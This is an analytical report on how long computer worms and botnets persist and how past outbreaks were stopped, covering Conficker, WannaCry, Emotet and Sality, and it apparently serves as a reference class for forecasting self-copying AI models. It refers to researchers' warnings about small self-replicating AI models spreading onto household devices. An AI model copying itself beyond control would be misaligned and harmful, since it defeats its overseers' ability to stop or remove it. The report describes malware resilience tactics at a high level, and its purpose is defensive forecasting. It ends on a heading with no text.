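Halstead and Righetti attribute the fall to better security, much of which Microsoft introduced because of the worms. Mail filters began to stop email worms, which made up most of the early cases. Microsoft introduced a new filter in 2003, and by the following year it was stopping more than 90% of spam. Microsoft also began to publish patches on a regular schedule in 2003. In 2004 it made updating the default in Windows XP, and the share of users with up-to-date systems rose from 5% to 90%.

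As a result, successful worms took more work to write. They cite an estimate that ILOVEYOU took about two person-weeks to write, and they think the components of WannaCry and NotPetya took at least a person-year of work by people with state-level skills. Even then, both worms relied on exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked in April 2017.

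Most of this is convincing, but the list probably exaggerates the fall. Halstead and Righetti argue that even if the damage figures are inflated, there is no reason to think the inflation changed over time, so the trend should still hold. But the supply of figures may have changed. Many of those for the early worms come from mi2g, a consultancy that published estimates about twenty years ago and that critics accused of spreading fear. Johansmeyer relies on it heavily, and for Mimail and Yaha he has no other estimate. If no comparable firm published billion-dollar damage estimates for later worms, those worms would be missing from the list however far they spread, as seems to have happened with Mirai.

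Mirai also shows that the improvements did not reach every kind of device. Mail filters and automatic Windows updates don't protect a camera or a cheap router whose owner doesn't know about patches. In that respect, many household devices today are more like the office computers of 2001 than those of 2026. This matters because Zhou and Freeman, the Anthropic researchers who warned of small self-copying models, were worried about these kinds of devices.

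Cases from before 2005 should therefore stay on the list if the conditions they depended on still exist somewhere. White and colleagues note that the Brain virus, one of the first for PCs, spread because people started their computers from diskettes, and that it became rare once computers started from hard disks. Brain is no longer useful for forecasting, and ILOVEYOU is nearly as obsolete, because it needed mail systems that would deliver the same suspicious attachment to millions of people. Code Red, Nimda, SQL Slammer and Sasser are still relevant because they could enter through software flaws without anyone opening a message, and plenty of machines with unpatched flaws are still online.

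This leaves seven worms in the table that could spread directly, four from before 2005 and three from after. Adding Morris, Stuxnet and Mirai makes ten. An analyst who insists on recent cases has only Conficker, WannaCry, NotPetya and any others added by hand. WannaCry and NotPetya appeared within weeks of each other and used exploits from the same leak, so they are not fully independent evidence, and a table that gives each of them equal weight needs a note explaining this.

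### Rules for recording a case

Two people working from the same sources should end up with the same list, so the rules for including a case have to be settled before anyone looks at the outcomes.

Variants are the main difficulty in deciding what counts as a case. The September 2002 WildList has seven entries for Klez. Thirty-eight participants had reported Klez.H, and only two had reported Klez.C. If every variant were a separate case, Klez would have seven times the influence of SirCam, although its variants shared most of their code and faced the same defences. It is better to treat a family as one case and to split off a variant only if it entered by a different route or had different code despite the similar name. Code Red II, for example, exploited the same flaw as Code Red but was a separate program, so it should have its own row.

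Merging variants can make a worm look more durable than it was. If an author releases a new version every two months, the family survives for as long as the author keeps working, even if each version dies out quickly. For a program beyond anyone's control, the relevant measure is how long it lasts without such help. The list should therefore include the date of the last new variant, so that an analyst can measure the decline from that point.

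The list also needs a rule for worms whose endings are unknown, because a worm that nobody mentions any more may still be active. According to the WildList Organization's *The WildList* (1995), the WildList's editors in its early years removed any virus that nobody had reported for over a year. Bontchev explains the risk of doing this with the example of a virus called Cascade. Reports of it had almost stopped, and some researchers suggested that it was extinct. Alan Solomon, who sold antivirus software, then released a version that deliberately failed to remove Cascade, and his company was soon getting a lot of reports about it. Customers hadn't mentioned the virus before because their software had been deleting it without any trouble.

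It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and count a worm as active after it has disappeared. By 2002 the WildList had become cumulative, and a name stayed on it until the participants asked for its removal, so an old worm on the list may have been gone for years.

A case should count as eradicated only if there is a positive reason to believe it is gone, as with the Morris worm, which could not survive a restart. If someone has seen a working copy, the entry should give the date of the last confirmed sighting and treat the case as censored from then on. NotPetya should be treated this way, since nobody has traced its last copy. Analysts should also accept "unknown" as an answer to any of the five tests of control in the previous section, and should not change it to "no".

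Stuxnet shows what a complete entry looks like.

| Column | Entry for Stuxnet |
|---|---|
| Reason for inclusion | Added by hand because it is famous |
| First known copy | November 2007, an early version that Symantec identified only in 2013 |
| Discovery | 17 June 2010 |
| Way in | USB sticks and local networks |
| Type of machine | Windows computers, some of them used to program industrial controllers |
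| Means of control | Command servers, uninstall routine, expiry date |
| Systems infected | About 100,000 by September 2010, counted from traffic to the command servers, so offline machines are missing |
| Variants | Merged into one case |
| Recall | No |
| Target | No |
| Containment within 30 days | Probably no |
| Eradication within a year | No |
| Reversible harm | No, at the intended site |
| Last confirmed sighting | 2015, in sinkhole records |
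| Ending | Censored |

People are most likely to leave out the column that gives the reason each case was included. With that column, an analyst can calculate a rate from the randomly drawn cases alone and use the famous ones to show in detail how an outbreak went. The infection count also needs its method beside it, because a count of machines that contact a sinkhole and an expert's guess about a whole country can differ several times over for the same worm.

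## Measuring how long infections last

The best record of a worm's decline is Conficker's. Its creators abandoned it early on, but defenders had taken over the addresses it contacted for instructions and kept logging those contacts for years. The logs show how quickly people clean up infected machines when nobody is maintaining the worm.

### Conficker's spread and abandonment

Microsoft patched the flaw on 23 October 2008, and Conficker broke out on 21 November. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) cites an estimate that a third of all machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. By then the worm's creators had released a second version, which could also spread through USB sticks and shared folders with weak passwords. Estimates for that month range from 9 to 15 million infected computers. The French navy had to isolate its network, and aircraft at several bases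 stayed on the ground because nobody could download their flight plans.

Conficker also made itself hard to remove. It switched off Windows updates and popular antivirus programs and blocked access to security companies' websites, so automatic tools that might have cleaned a machine often couldn't reach it.

Its authors avoided the weakness of a fixed command server. Every day each copy calculated a new list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them. The authors had to register only one of those names to give orders, while defenders had to block all of them every day. Researchers worked out the calculation, so they knew the names in advance, but the names fell under eight top-level domains (endings such as .com) run by different organisations.

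In February 2009 Microsoft announced an industry group that became known as the Conficker Working Group. It included antivirus companies, academic researchers and ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names. The group registered or blocked the domain names that Conficker generated and directed many of them to sinkholes. It made small errors on two days in March, and the worm's authors used them to update part of the botnet to a version that generated 50,000 names a day and could pass updates directly between infected machines.

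In April the authors finally made some money by installing a program that sold fake antivirus software for $50 to $100. Close to a million people bought it. Police in several countries arrested people connected with the scheme in 2011. By then most of the botnet had long been out of its authors' reach, and the working group's success had removed any chance that they could recall it.

But the worm could spread without commands. According to Asghari and colleagues, the number of infections in most countries peaked around the end of 2010, two years after the outbreak and well over a year after the patches and sinkholes were in place. Conficker therefore falls far short of passing the thirty-day containment test. The researchers found no event that explains the peak. The worm seems to have run out of unprotected machines, sooner in countries where it had spread faster.

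A review financed by the US Department of Homeland Security concluded that the group's greatest achievement was keeping the worm's author from using the botnet, and its greatest failure was the cleanup of infected computers. According to SecurityWeek, the review added that a full cleanup may have been unrealistic. Nazario, who led the cleanup effort, told Threatpost's *Conficker Working Group* that members discussed sending consumers millions of CDs with a removal program hidden among songs and game demos, but decided against it.

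### Counting infected machines

A sinkhole records the internet address of each machine that contacts it, and the time. Many internet providers periodically change their customers' addresses, so an address doesn't reliably identify a machine. Asghari and colleagues report that a German subscriber's address typically changed every 24 hours, while a Dutch subscriber could keep the same one for months. An infected computer in Germany could therefore appear in the logs under seven addresses in a week, while one in the Netherlands could appear under a single address.

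Shared addresses cause the opposite error. If a provider puts many customers behind a single address, the sinkhole may count hundreds of infections as one. Address sharing was so common in India that the Delft researchers left the country out. They also left out Malaysia, where the counts dropped and fluctuated for months at a time, probably because somebody was filtering traffic leaving the country.

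The number of addresses a sinkhole logs depends heavily on how long the count runs. In six weeks at the end of 2014, the Conficker sinkhole logged 12 million different addresses, when close to one million machines were infected. In all of 2013 it logged 120 million. Treating the 12 million addresses as machines would suggest that the worm had hardly shrunk since January 2009.

Counts of addresses are sometimes mistaken for counts of infected computers. In October 2009 eWeek correctly reported that more than 7 million addresses had contacted the Conficker Working Group's tracking systems. Senki's archive of the group's material, *Conficker Working Group*, gives what appears to be the same figure as the number of infected systems. In early 2011 at least four million addresses were still contacting the sinkholes each day, which a SecurityWeek article took to mean about two million computers.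 That estimate is plausible, because Microsoft's security software was detecting Conficker on about 1.7 million computers at the time.

The Delft group avoided most of the problem by counting the different addresses in each hour and averaging the counts, since few machines change address within an hour. The hourly figure is far below the true total because it misses computers that are switched off or don't connect during that hour. It can still be used to measure the rate of decline, as long as it misses roughly the same share each time.

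A network telescope is a block of unused internet addresses that researchers monitor. Nobody has a legitimate reason to send traffic there, so most of what arrives comes from programs trying addresses at random. The internet research organisation CAIDA was already running a telescope covering about 1/256 of all addresses when Conficker appeared, so it recorded the first few hours of the outbreak, before any sinkhole for Conficker existed. *Hybrid Epidemics* (2014) uses those records to model the outbreak, but had to exclude every source that was sending similar traffic before it began. No telescope can detect a copy that spreads only by USB stick or within an office network.

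Antivirus companies publish detections, which are the hardest to interpret. A detection may be an existing infection or a failed attempt on a protected machine. An infected computer without antivirus software isn't counted, but it can cause many detections on its neighbours. eWeek's *Venerable Conficker Worm Survives on Obsolete Legacy Systems* quotes an administrator who said "One infected machine will bang on all the others" after he found the worm on a few old Windows XP machines at a law firm, where it kept causing trouble for internet telephones on the same network.

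The table shows how the published figures for Conficker mix these measures.

| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| January 2009 | 9 to 15 million | Early estimates of machines |
| October 2009 | More than 7 million | Addresses |
| Early 2011 | At least 4 million | Addresses per day |
| 2014 | Nearly 1 million | Machines |
| End of 2014 | 12 million | Addresses over six weeks |
| June 2016 | About 600,000 | Addresses |
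| 2019 | 500,000 | Estimate of machines |
| September 2020 | Up to 150,000 per month | Detections by one antivirus company |

*After 12 Years, Malware’s puzzling Nuisance Worm Conficker Refuses To Die* reports the most recent of these, which the antivirus company Bitdefender supplied. Brazil, India, Thailand and the Philippines had most of the detections. Smarter MSP, a trade publication, dates the figure to September 2020. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count since, so the entry for Conficker should give 2020 as the last confirmed sighting and list the end date as unknown.

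### Cleanup rates in 62 countries

Asghari and colleagues used the sinkhole logs from February 2009 to September 2014 to study whether national cleanup programmes worked. Germany had opened a centre that identified infected customers, notified them through their internet providers, and offered removal tools and a telephone helpline. Australia, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands also had programmes.

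For each of 62 countries, the researchers divided the hourly count by the number of broadband subscribers and removed the sudden drops caused by sinkhole outages. They then fitted a two-part curve in which infections first grow quickly and level off as the worm runs out of machines to infect, then fall by a constant percentage each week. The curve explained at least 95% of the variation over time in every country.

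The median country's infections fell by 0.9% a week, or 37% a year, a half-life of about a year and a half. Infections fell by 23% a year in the slowest countries and by over 50% in the fastest. The imaginary router worm in the opening section, with its half-life of six months, therefore declined faster than infections in the median country.

Countries with a national programme had no better cleanup rates than the others. A statistical test of the difference gave a p-value of 0.54, meaning that a gap at least as large would turn up more than half the time by chance alone. The programmes worked through internet providers, and in most of these countries between two thirds and nine tenths of the infected machines were on the networks of consumer providers. The programmes' limited reach into companies and universities therefore probably doesn't explain the result.

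The finding is good evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't rule out a small one. Only about half a dozen of the 62 countries had programmes. The German organisers also told the researchers that much of their country's response to Conficker came before the centre opened. Finland, which had been notifying and helping owners of infected machines since 2005, had consistently low infection rates.

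Internet providers may also have ignored the worm because it no longer did anything. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016), a study of the Dutch programme, points out that they had less reason to clean up machines infected with Conficker than machines that send spam. Asghari and colleagues think this was short-sighted. When they compared the Conficker logs with those for GameoverZeus, a more dangerous botnet, they found about 15% of the GameoverZeus addresses in both. Changing and shared addresses may inflate that figure, but a day-by-day comparison still gave 6%, which is a lot for two programs that had each infected only a small share of all computers.

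Two North American providers that had tried to help told the researchers that some customers repeatedly ignored the warnings, and that others cleaned their computers but were soon reinfected.

The general state of a country's computers did matter. Software piracy and the level of technological development together explained 78% of the variation in peak infection levels, after adjusting for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off updates because they fear losing use of the software.

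In many countries, Conficker declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, the systems it mostly infected. The infected machines therefore belonged disproportionately to people who were slow to replace their computers. "They might remain infected forever," Asghari said of these users in CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete*.

### The threshold for persistence

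Asghari and colleagues described the decline without explaining it, but a simple model from epidemiology shows why some worms persist and others die out. Let N be the number of vulnerable machines and I the number currently infected. Each infected machine would infect β others per week if all the rest were vulnerable and clean, and owners clean up a share δ of the infected machines per week. A cleaned machine can catch the worm again. The number of infected machines then changes at the rate

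dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N) − δI.

The first term is the rate of new infections, and the second is the rate of cleanup. The first includes the factor 1 − I/N because an attempt on a machine that already has the worm has no effect. When few machines are infected, this factor is close to 1, so the number of infected machines grows if β is greater than δ and shrinks if β is smaller. The threshold for persistence is therefore β = δ. Above it, the outbreak settles at N(1 − δ/β) infected machines and stays there indefinitely, even though owners keep cleaning them.

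Suppose there are 100,000 vulnerable routers and β is 1 per week. If owners clean up at a rate of 0.5 per week, the outbreak levels off at 50,000 infected routers. At 0.9 it levels off at 10,000, and at 1.1 it dies out. If the cleanup rate stays just below β, cleanup can go on for years without eliminating the worm. Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM applied this kind of model to computer viruses in 1991 and concluded, among other things, that an imperfect defence can be highly effective as long as it keeps a virus below the threshold at which it can sustain its spread.

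Patching lowers β, because a worm that tries addresses at random finds fewer victims when fewer machines are vulnerable. An outbreak that has been stable for a year can therefore fall below the threshold even if nobody cleans infected machines any faster.

The model assumes that every machine is equally likely to infect every other. This roughly fits worms that pick addresses at random, but it fits email worms poorly because some people have ten contacts and others have thousands. The physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani showed in 2001 that the threshold disappears on a very large network with a few extremely well-connected members. Even a virus that spreads weakly can survive there at a low level, because it keeps reinfecting the hubs and spreading from them. Real networks are finite, so they have a threshold, but it can be very low.

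Below the threshold, once few machines are infected, the number falls at a roughly constant percentage rate, λ = δ − β. This rate is easy to misread because it is the cleanup rate minus the reinfection rate. If β is 1 per week and δ is 1.1, the average infection lasts less than a week, but the number of infected machines takes about seven weeks to halve. Conficker's half-life of a year and a half could mean that owners left the worm alone for years, or that they removed it fairly often and kept getting it back. An analyst can't tell which from the sinkhole logs. The North American providers' customers evidently did some of each.

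This is one reason why Asghari and colleagues gave up on epidemic models for their data. The standard model assumes that a cleaned machine is immune. It fitted reasonably well, but they knew that companies had serious trouble with reinfection. For some countries, several combinations of infection and cleanup rates fitted equally well. That doesn't matter for forecasting an outbreak, but it makes the separate rates useless for judging a policy.

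### From half-life to the last copy

If N0 machines are infected at the start and the number falls at a constant rate λ, then N0·e^(−λt) are left after a time t. Setting this equal to one machine gives the time to the last copy:

t = ln(N0)/λ.

A worm that falls from 10 million machines to 1 million in six years declines at a rate of ln(10)/6, or 0.38 per year, which gives it a half-life of about 1.8 years. At that rate, the time to the last copy is ln(10,000,000)/0.38, or about 42 years. Defenders who have removed 90% of the infections after six years are only a seventh of the way through the time to eradication, because each further tenfold reduction takes another six years.

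The formula gives 42 years as the point when one copy is left on average. If machines are cleaned up independently of one another, there is still a 63% chance at that point that at least one copy is running somewhere. The chance falls to 5% at about 50 years.

How long the worm lasts depends much more on the rate of cleanup than on the size of the outbreak. If it had peaked at 1 million machines instead of 10 million, it would last 36 years instead of 42. Doubling the rate of cleanup would cut the 42 years to 21. An infection count that is wrong by a factor of three therefore shifts the estimated time to eradication by only about three years, while the same error in the rate of decline triples the estimate or cuts it to a third.

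At the median Delft rate, a worm on 10 million machines would last about 34 years. It would last about 62 years at the rate of the slowest countries, and about 23 years if the number of infected machines halved every year. The slowest countries should get the most weight, because a worm isn't eradicated until the last country is free of it.

All these figures assume a constant rate, but the rate usually changes. Some owners clean their machines soon and others almost never do, so the second group's machines make up a growing share of those still infected. Suppose that 9 million of 10 million infected machines have a half-life of one year, and the other million, perhaps old computers that run factory equipment, have a half-life of five. After six years about 576,000 infected machines are left, three quarters of them from the slower group, and the last copy disappears about 100 years after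 the start. An analyst who fits a single rate to the first six years will get a half-life of about 1.5 years and predict that the last copy will disappear after only 34.

Something like this seems to have happened to Conficker. Trend Micro's *Examining CONFICKER/DOWNAD's Impact on Legacy Systems* gives 2.6 million detections for 2012, 1.8 million for 2013 and 288,000 for 2014. Detections then stopped falling. There were about 300,000 in 2016, and there had already been some 330,000 in 2017 when Dark Reading's *Conficker* reported the figures late that year. Government, manufacturing and healthcare made up 41% of the 2017 detections for the worm's most common version. Organisations in these industries often keep old systems because replacing them is expensive or would break something else.

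Detections are a weak measure, but estimates of the number of infected machines also suggest that the decline slowed. If the Delft median had continued to apply after 2014, the million infected machines would have fallen to about 110,000 by the middle of 2019. The estimate for that year was 500,000, nearly five times as many. The basis for that estimate is unclear, so the comparison is rough at best, but it suggests that an analyst shouldn't assume a worm's rate of decline in its middle years will hold in later ones.

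Aging hardware and rarity also shorten the tail. Conficker needs old versions of Windows, and a computer from 2008 will not run for a century, although a company may copy its old system onto new hardware to keep a machine tool going. Once a worm is rare enough, its surviving copies may no longer find each other's networks, which would stop reinfection. A forecast of 40 or 100 years means that the worm will last about as long as the equipment it runs on.

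Abrupt changes in the count need checking too. Conficker infections in China dropped massively in late 2010. Asghari and colleagues found signs that this might reflect a sudden spread of IPv6, a newer type of internet address that the sinkhole couldn't observe directly. If so, many of the machines may still have been infected but no longer counted.

### Lifetimes of other malware

No comparable data exist for most of the famous worms. Asghari and colleagues note that the early models of Code Red and Slammer used data covering just a few weeks. That is long enough to study how a worm spreads, but too short to show how long infections last.

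Still, the two worms are useful to compare with the Morris worm, which also ran only in a computer's memory but died out within about five weeks. Slammer came out in January 2003, half a year after Microsoft published the patch, and monitoring networks were still recording its traffic years later. Restarting a machine removed the worm but left the flaw open, and with enough infected machines trying addresses at random, one of them would eventually infect it again. In terms of the model, Slammer had a very high δ and an even higher β.

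Code Red's author wrote the worm to stop spreading on the 20th of each month. It stopped in July 2001 but started again on 1 August, probably from computers whose clocks showed the wrong date. A count on 25 July would have made the worm look nearly extinct.

Blaster, which spread among Windows computers in August 2003, faced a more determined cleanup. Many people downloaded Microsoft's removal tool, and somebody released a second worm that tried to delete Blaster and install the patch. But researchers at the University of Michigan who were monitoring unused internet addresses found that Blaster was still active a year later.

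The older virus data instead measure the lifetime of a whole strain. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani used monthly reports of virus incidents from 1996 to 2000 to calculate what share of viruses was still being reported a given time after first appearing. The share fell at a nearly constant rate. For viruses that infected the startup area of a disk or travelled in documents, it was down to about 37% after fourteen months. Viruses that infected program files lasted about half as long. The researchers considered these lifetimes long, given that antivirus companies usually had a remedy within days or weeks. The lifetimes look short compared with Conficker's, but a strain can stop appearing in reports well before its last copy is gone, as the Cascade virus did.

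More recent measurements cover household devices. A sinkhole at first recorded more than 14,000 networks infected with VPNFilter, which targeted routers. Trend Micro's *VPNFilter Two Years Later* found 5,447 still infected after more than two years. This corresponds to a half-life of roughly one and a half to two years, close to the Delft median for Conficker, although the devices and the period were quite different. Two cases aren't enough to establish a rule, but they make a half-life of a year or two a reasonable starting guess for malware that nobody maintains and that owners don't notice.

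Mozi, a botnet of routers, video recorders and similar devices that appeared in 2019, has not declined like that. In late 2023 somebody sent its machines a program that removed it, and many people assumed it was finished. *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, measured it for ten months in 2025 and found an average of 12,501 infected devices a day. An earlier study had found about 17,000 in 2022. The 2025 measurements showed no new versions or instructions, so nobody seems to have been maintaining the botnet.

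Individual Mozi infections were surprisingly brief, with a median of about 10 hours and a mean of about 49. If new infections had stopped and the rest had ended at a constant rate with that mean, the last of the 12,501 would have gone in less than three weeks. But the total hardly changed over ten months, so each infection led, on average, to one other before it ended. Mozi persists because new infections offset cleanup, so a half-life doesn't describe how long the botnet lasts.

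Mohammed and colleagues identified each infection by a number that a copy of Mozi gets when it starts, so a device that restarts and catches Mozi again an hour later counts as two short infections. They could also time an infection only while it was attacking the addresses they monitored. Many devices were therefore probably infected for much more than 10 hours in total. The conclusion still holds, because frequent reinfection keeps the botnet going. A small number of devices do stay infected. Among those that appeared most often in other devices' contact lists, 83 were active the whole time the researchers were collecting the lists.

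The supply of vulnerable devices isn't fixed either. In September 2025 infections in Pakistan rose sharply, from 4 infected addresses to 1,014 at one internet provider. Most of the attacks from the affected networks now used a flaw in an old Netgear router. Mohammed and colleagues suspect that someone had connected a batch of old devices. N is constant in the equation, but here it can grow years after a worm's authors have left. Zhou and Freeman's warning about self-copying AI also concerned cheap household devices, so Mozi may be a better guide to that risk than Conficker is.

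Sality may have the longest lifetime on record. Police and their partners disrupted the botnet in September 2026, after 23 years (Arghire 2026, *23-Year-Old Sality P2P Botnet Disrupted*). The operation also took down web addresses that supplied Sality's payloads, which suggests that it still had operators. Its age is therefore evidence of how long people can keep a botnet going, and shouldn't be averaged with the ages of abandoned worms.

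### Cases whose end nobody has seen

Most of the worms in this section have no known end date, which makes them censored cases in statistical terms. The obvious ways of handling censored cases give wrong answers.

In a hypothetical study of five worms, the first died out after one year and the second after three. Researchers lost track of the third after two years, while it was still running. The last two were still running after ten years, when the study ended. An analyst who drops the three unfinished cases would report that worms last two years on average and that none lasts more than three. Treating the last sighting of each worm as the date it died out is a little better, but it still implies that the two longest-running worms died out at ten years.

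Statisticians use the Kaplan–Meier method to count each case for as long as somebody was observing it. Medical researchers use it for patients who leave a trial before it ends. At the end of the first year, all five worms were under observation and one died, so the share surviving is 4/5, or 80%. The lost worm counts as a survivor for the first two years but has dropped out by the third. Of the three worms still under observation then, one died and two went on, so the share becomes 80% × 2/3, or 53%, and stays there until the tenth year.

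If the death rate seems roughly constant, an even simpler way to estimate it is to divide the number of deaths by the total observation time. The five worms were observed for 1 + 3 + 2 + 10 + 10 = 26 years in total, and two of them died. That is one death per 13 years, far from the careless analyst's two-year average. With only two deaths, the estimate is very uncertain, and a third would change it to about one death per 8.7 years.

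Both methods assume that cases drop out of observation for reasons unrelated to how close they are to ending. For malware this is often false. Jisc, which runs the network for British universities, switched off its own monitoring for Conficker in February 2014 because a handful of alerts a day no longer justified the effort (Jisc, 2014). If researchers tend to stop watching worms that are nearly gone, the worms they lose track of die out sooner than the ones they still watch, and both methods overestimate how long worms last.

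Records can also understate how long an infection lasted. Police seized the servers of Retadup, a worm that spreads by USB stick, in 2019, and a reasonable analyst might have recorded its end that year. In November 2026 it was spreading again and delivering other malware, according to Securelist's *The Retadup USB worm is back to spread CoffeeLoader* (2026). The 2019 end date would be wrong if the worm had survived unnoticed, but if somebody released it again, the original outbreak may have ended as recorded, and the new one needs its own row in the list.

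An analyst can deal with both errors by doing the calculation twice, first assuming that every lost worm died the day after its last sighting, then assuming that every lost worm is still running. For the five imaginary worms, the share surviving three years is 40% on the first assumption and 60% on the second. If the two answers for a real list are far apart, more statistics won't help, and somebody has to look for surviving copies.

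## What stopped past outbreaks and what came back

Retadup was spreading again seven years after police seized its servers. Malware can return after a takedown because copies on forgotten machines keep spreading, because the operators infect new computers, or because someone else obtains the code and releases a new version. Most methods of stopping an outbreak prevent only some of these, so an infection can persist even after a takedown that police rightly call a success.

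### An accidental kill switch

WannaCry began spreading on 12 May 2017 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. On each new machine, the worm first tried to reach a web address with a long, meaningless name that nobody had registered. If nothing answered, it encrypted the machine's files and looked for other machines to infect; otherwise it stopped. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the address for about ten dollars to track the infections, and learned only afterwards that he had halted the worm. Halstead and Righetti say it had been running for seven hours when he halted it.

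Nobody knows for certain why the authors included this check. It may have been a crude way to detect the simulated networks researchers use to study malware, since these often answer every request.

The kill switch worked worldwide and cost almost nothing, but it didn't delete any copies of the worm or fix any flaws. It also failed on any machine that couldn't reach the address, so a company that blocked the suspicious-looking name on its own network reactivated the worm there. Within days, other people had altered the program to ignore the answer. Many of the altered copies could no longer encrypt files, which made them less harmful but also easier to overlook. In August 2018, a variant of WannaCry stopped production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. WannaCry therefore passes the thirty-day test for containment, thanks to a lucky find, but fails the one-year test for eradication.

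### Seizing the command servers

A botnet controlled from a few servers is easy to disable. In May 2026 the Dutch authorities acted against a botnet of more than 17 million devices after a tip from a security researcher. According to Ars Technica's *Botnet of more than 17 million devices dismantled* (2026), its operators managed it from 200 servers. Police seized several of them from a hosting provider, and the provider took the botnet offline without the devices' owners having to do anything.

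Operators often set up spare channels for this reason, and defenders then have to close all of them at once. Glassworm, a botnet that targeted software developers, had four. The security company CrowdStrike, Google and the Shadowserver Foundation cut off all four simultaneously on 26 May 2026 (CrowdStrike, *Disrupting Glassworm*, 2026). If they had missed one, the operators could have used it to direct the infected machines to a new server.

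But a sinkhole leaves the malware on the infected machines. The FBI and its partners redirected VPNFilter, the router malware from the previous section, to a sinkhole in May 2018. Nearly four years later, Shadowserver (2022) was still sending network owners daily reports so they could clean up their devices. By then British and American agencies had discovered Cyclops Blink, which they considered a more advanced replacement for VPNFilter. The people behind VPNFilter had apparently abandoned their old infections and started again with new code.

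### Ordering machines to delete the malware

Police who control a botnet's servers can also use them to order every infected machine to remove the malware. The largest well-documented attempt was against Emotet, which began in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details and became a delivery service for other criminals' malware. Investigators counted 1.6 million infected computers between April 2020 and mid-January 2021, including 45,000 in the United States, according to Nextgov's *Justice Notches Major Win with Global Botnet Takedown* (2021).

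The Emotet takedown came in January 2021, after more than two years of joint work. Schneier on Security's *Police Have Disrupted the Emotet Botnet* (2021) lists agencies from eight countries. According to an affidavit for an American search warrant, foreign police working with the FBI got into an overseas server that distributed Emotet's updates and replaced the malware with a file of their own. Infected computers downloaded the file as an ordinary update. It cut them off from the operators and was due to start an uninstall routine on 25 April.

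It is uncertain how many computers ran that routine. SecurityWeek (2021) reported roughly one million. But nine days before the uninstall date, German police said they had redirected "more than 50,000 IT systems" to their own servers, according to TechTarget's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*. The 1.6 million figure is a total over nine and a half months, so it includes computers whose owners had already cleaned them. A reasonable range for analysis is 50,000 to one million.

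The routine deleted the entries that made Windows start Emotet, tried to move the program file, failed because of a bug, and quit. This still counts as removal, even though an inert file stayed on the disk. The more serious gap was that the police file did not remove other malware, as My TechDecisions noted. Emotet was used to install other malware, so many of the computers cleaned of Emotet probably still had other infections.

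Emotet returned on 14 November 2021, less than seven months after the uninstall date. Its operators rebuilt it by having machines infected with TrickBot, a botnet that Emotet had helped to spread, download a new version. By March 2022 it had infected about 130,000 machines in 179 countries, according to Black Lotus Labs' *What Global Network Visibility Reveals about the Resurgence* (2022). That is about 8% of the earlier total, in less than half the time. The deletion may well have worked on every computer it reached, but it couldn't take away the operators' source code or business contacts.

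In August 2023, the FBI redirected the Qakbot botnet's traffic through its own servers and sent the infected computers an uninstaller under a search warrant, Courthouse News reports. The FBI found more than 700,000 infected computers, over 200,000 of them in the United States. Microsoft reported new emails spreading Qakbot that December.

In September 2023, the French company Sekoia found a server that controlled a version of the spying tool PlugX belonging to Mustang Panda, a Chinese state-backed group. French police had control of the infrastructure by July 2024, according to Courthouse News. The malware had a built-in command to delete itself and its files, and the FBI tested this command to make sure it didn't affect anything else on the computer.

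The same server could have sent the command to every infected machine in the world, but a court can authorise this only within its own country. The Justice Department (2025) obtained the first of nine warrants in Pennsylvania in August 2024, and the last expired on 3 January 2025. They covered about 4,258 US computers and networks. Sekoia had seen around 100,000 IP addresses contact the server each day, so the American operation can have cleaned only a small share of the infected machines. Cleaning the rest depended on what other governments were willing to authorise.

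The effort took sixteen months from Sekoia's discovery. Because this version of PlugX also copied itself to USB sticks, a cleaned computer could catch it again from an infected stick.

### Botnets without a central server

In a peer-to-peer botnet, each infected machine keeps a list of other infected machines and gets its instructions from them, so defenders have no central server to seize. They usually can't send a false order either, because the operator signs each order with a private key and the machines ignore anything without a valid signature. Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues examined the peer-to-peer botnets running in November 2012 in *SoK* and found that all of them used such signatures.

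The weak point of a peer-to-peer botnet is the list of peers that each infected machine keeps. No central authority verifies members, so an infected machine has to accept unknown peers, and some of these can be run by defenders. If defenders get their own addresses onto every list and push out the real ones, each infected machine connects only to sinkholes.

Sality, which first appeared in 2003 and had a peer-to-peer version by early 2008, was among the hardest to attack in this way. Even counting its machines was difficult. Rossow and colleagues used a crawler, a program that asked each machine for its list of peers and then contacted them, and found about 24,000 addresses in 24 hours. They also planted sensors, fake members that waited for others to contact them, which logged about a million addresses on the same day. The crawler couldn't reach most infected machines because they were behind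 firewalls or home routers that block incoming connections.

Each Sality machine also rated the other machines on its list. It checked every 40 minutes whether they still responded, and a new machine could replace only those with bad ratings. The researchers got good ratings for their sinkholes by following the protocol for weeks. Removing the infected machines from the lists was harder. The researchers found a flaw that let them corrupt a well-rated entry, but only on machines they could contact directly, and they called the design "extremely resilient to sinkholing".

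The Sality network lasted almost fourteen more years. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) describes the operation that isolated it on 31 August 2026. The company first emptied the peer lists on the publicly reachable machines that the rest of the network relied on. It then waited for the machines behind firewalls to contact its sinkholes during their regular checks, and emptied their lists too. The operator couldn't repair the flaws in the protocol because Sality spread by attaching itself to program files, and a corrected version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files.

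Europol had coordinated police work against the Sality botnet since 2017, according to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026). The Record reported no arrests, and the authorities have not named the operator.

The operation cut off more than 15,000 machines but cleaned none of them. CrowdStrike warns that the malware on those machines is still active. Sality doesn't need orders to copy itself through shared folders and USB sticks, so it can presumably keep spreading. Cleanup now depends on Shadowserver, which is working with internet providers to notify the owners. Previous efforts of this kind, such as the national programmes against Conficker, give little reason to expect quick results.

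The lack of a central server does not by itself explain why some botnets lasted so long. Sality survived because it was hard to attack, but Rossow and colleagues point out that ZeroAccess was one of the longest-lived peer-to-peer botnets of its time even though its design made it fairly easy to sinkhole. Kelihos was even easier to sinkhole, and it survived because its operators kept replacing it. Researchers disabled its first version in September 2011 and its second in March 2012, but KrebsOnSecurity reported that a third was running within hours of the second takedown.

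### The Mozi shutdown

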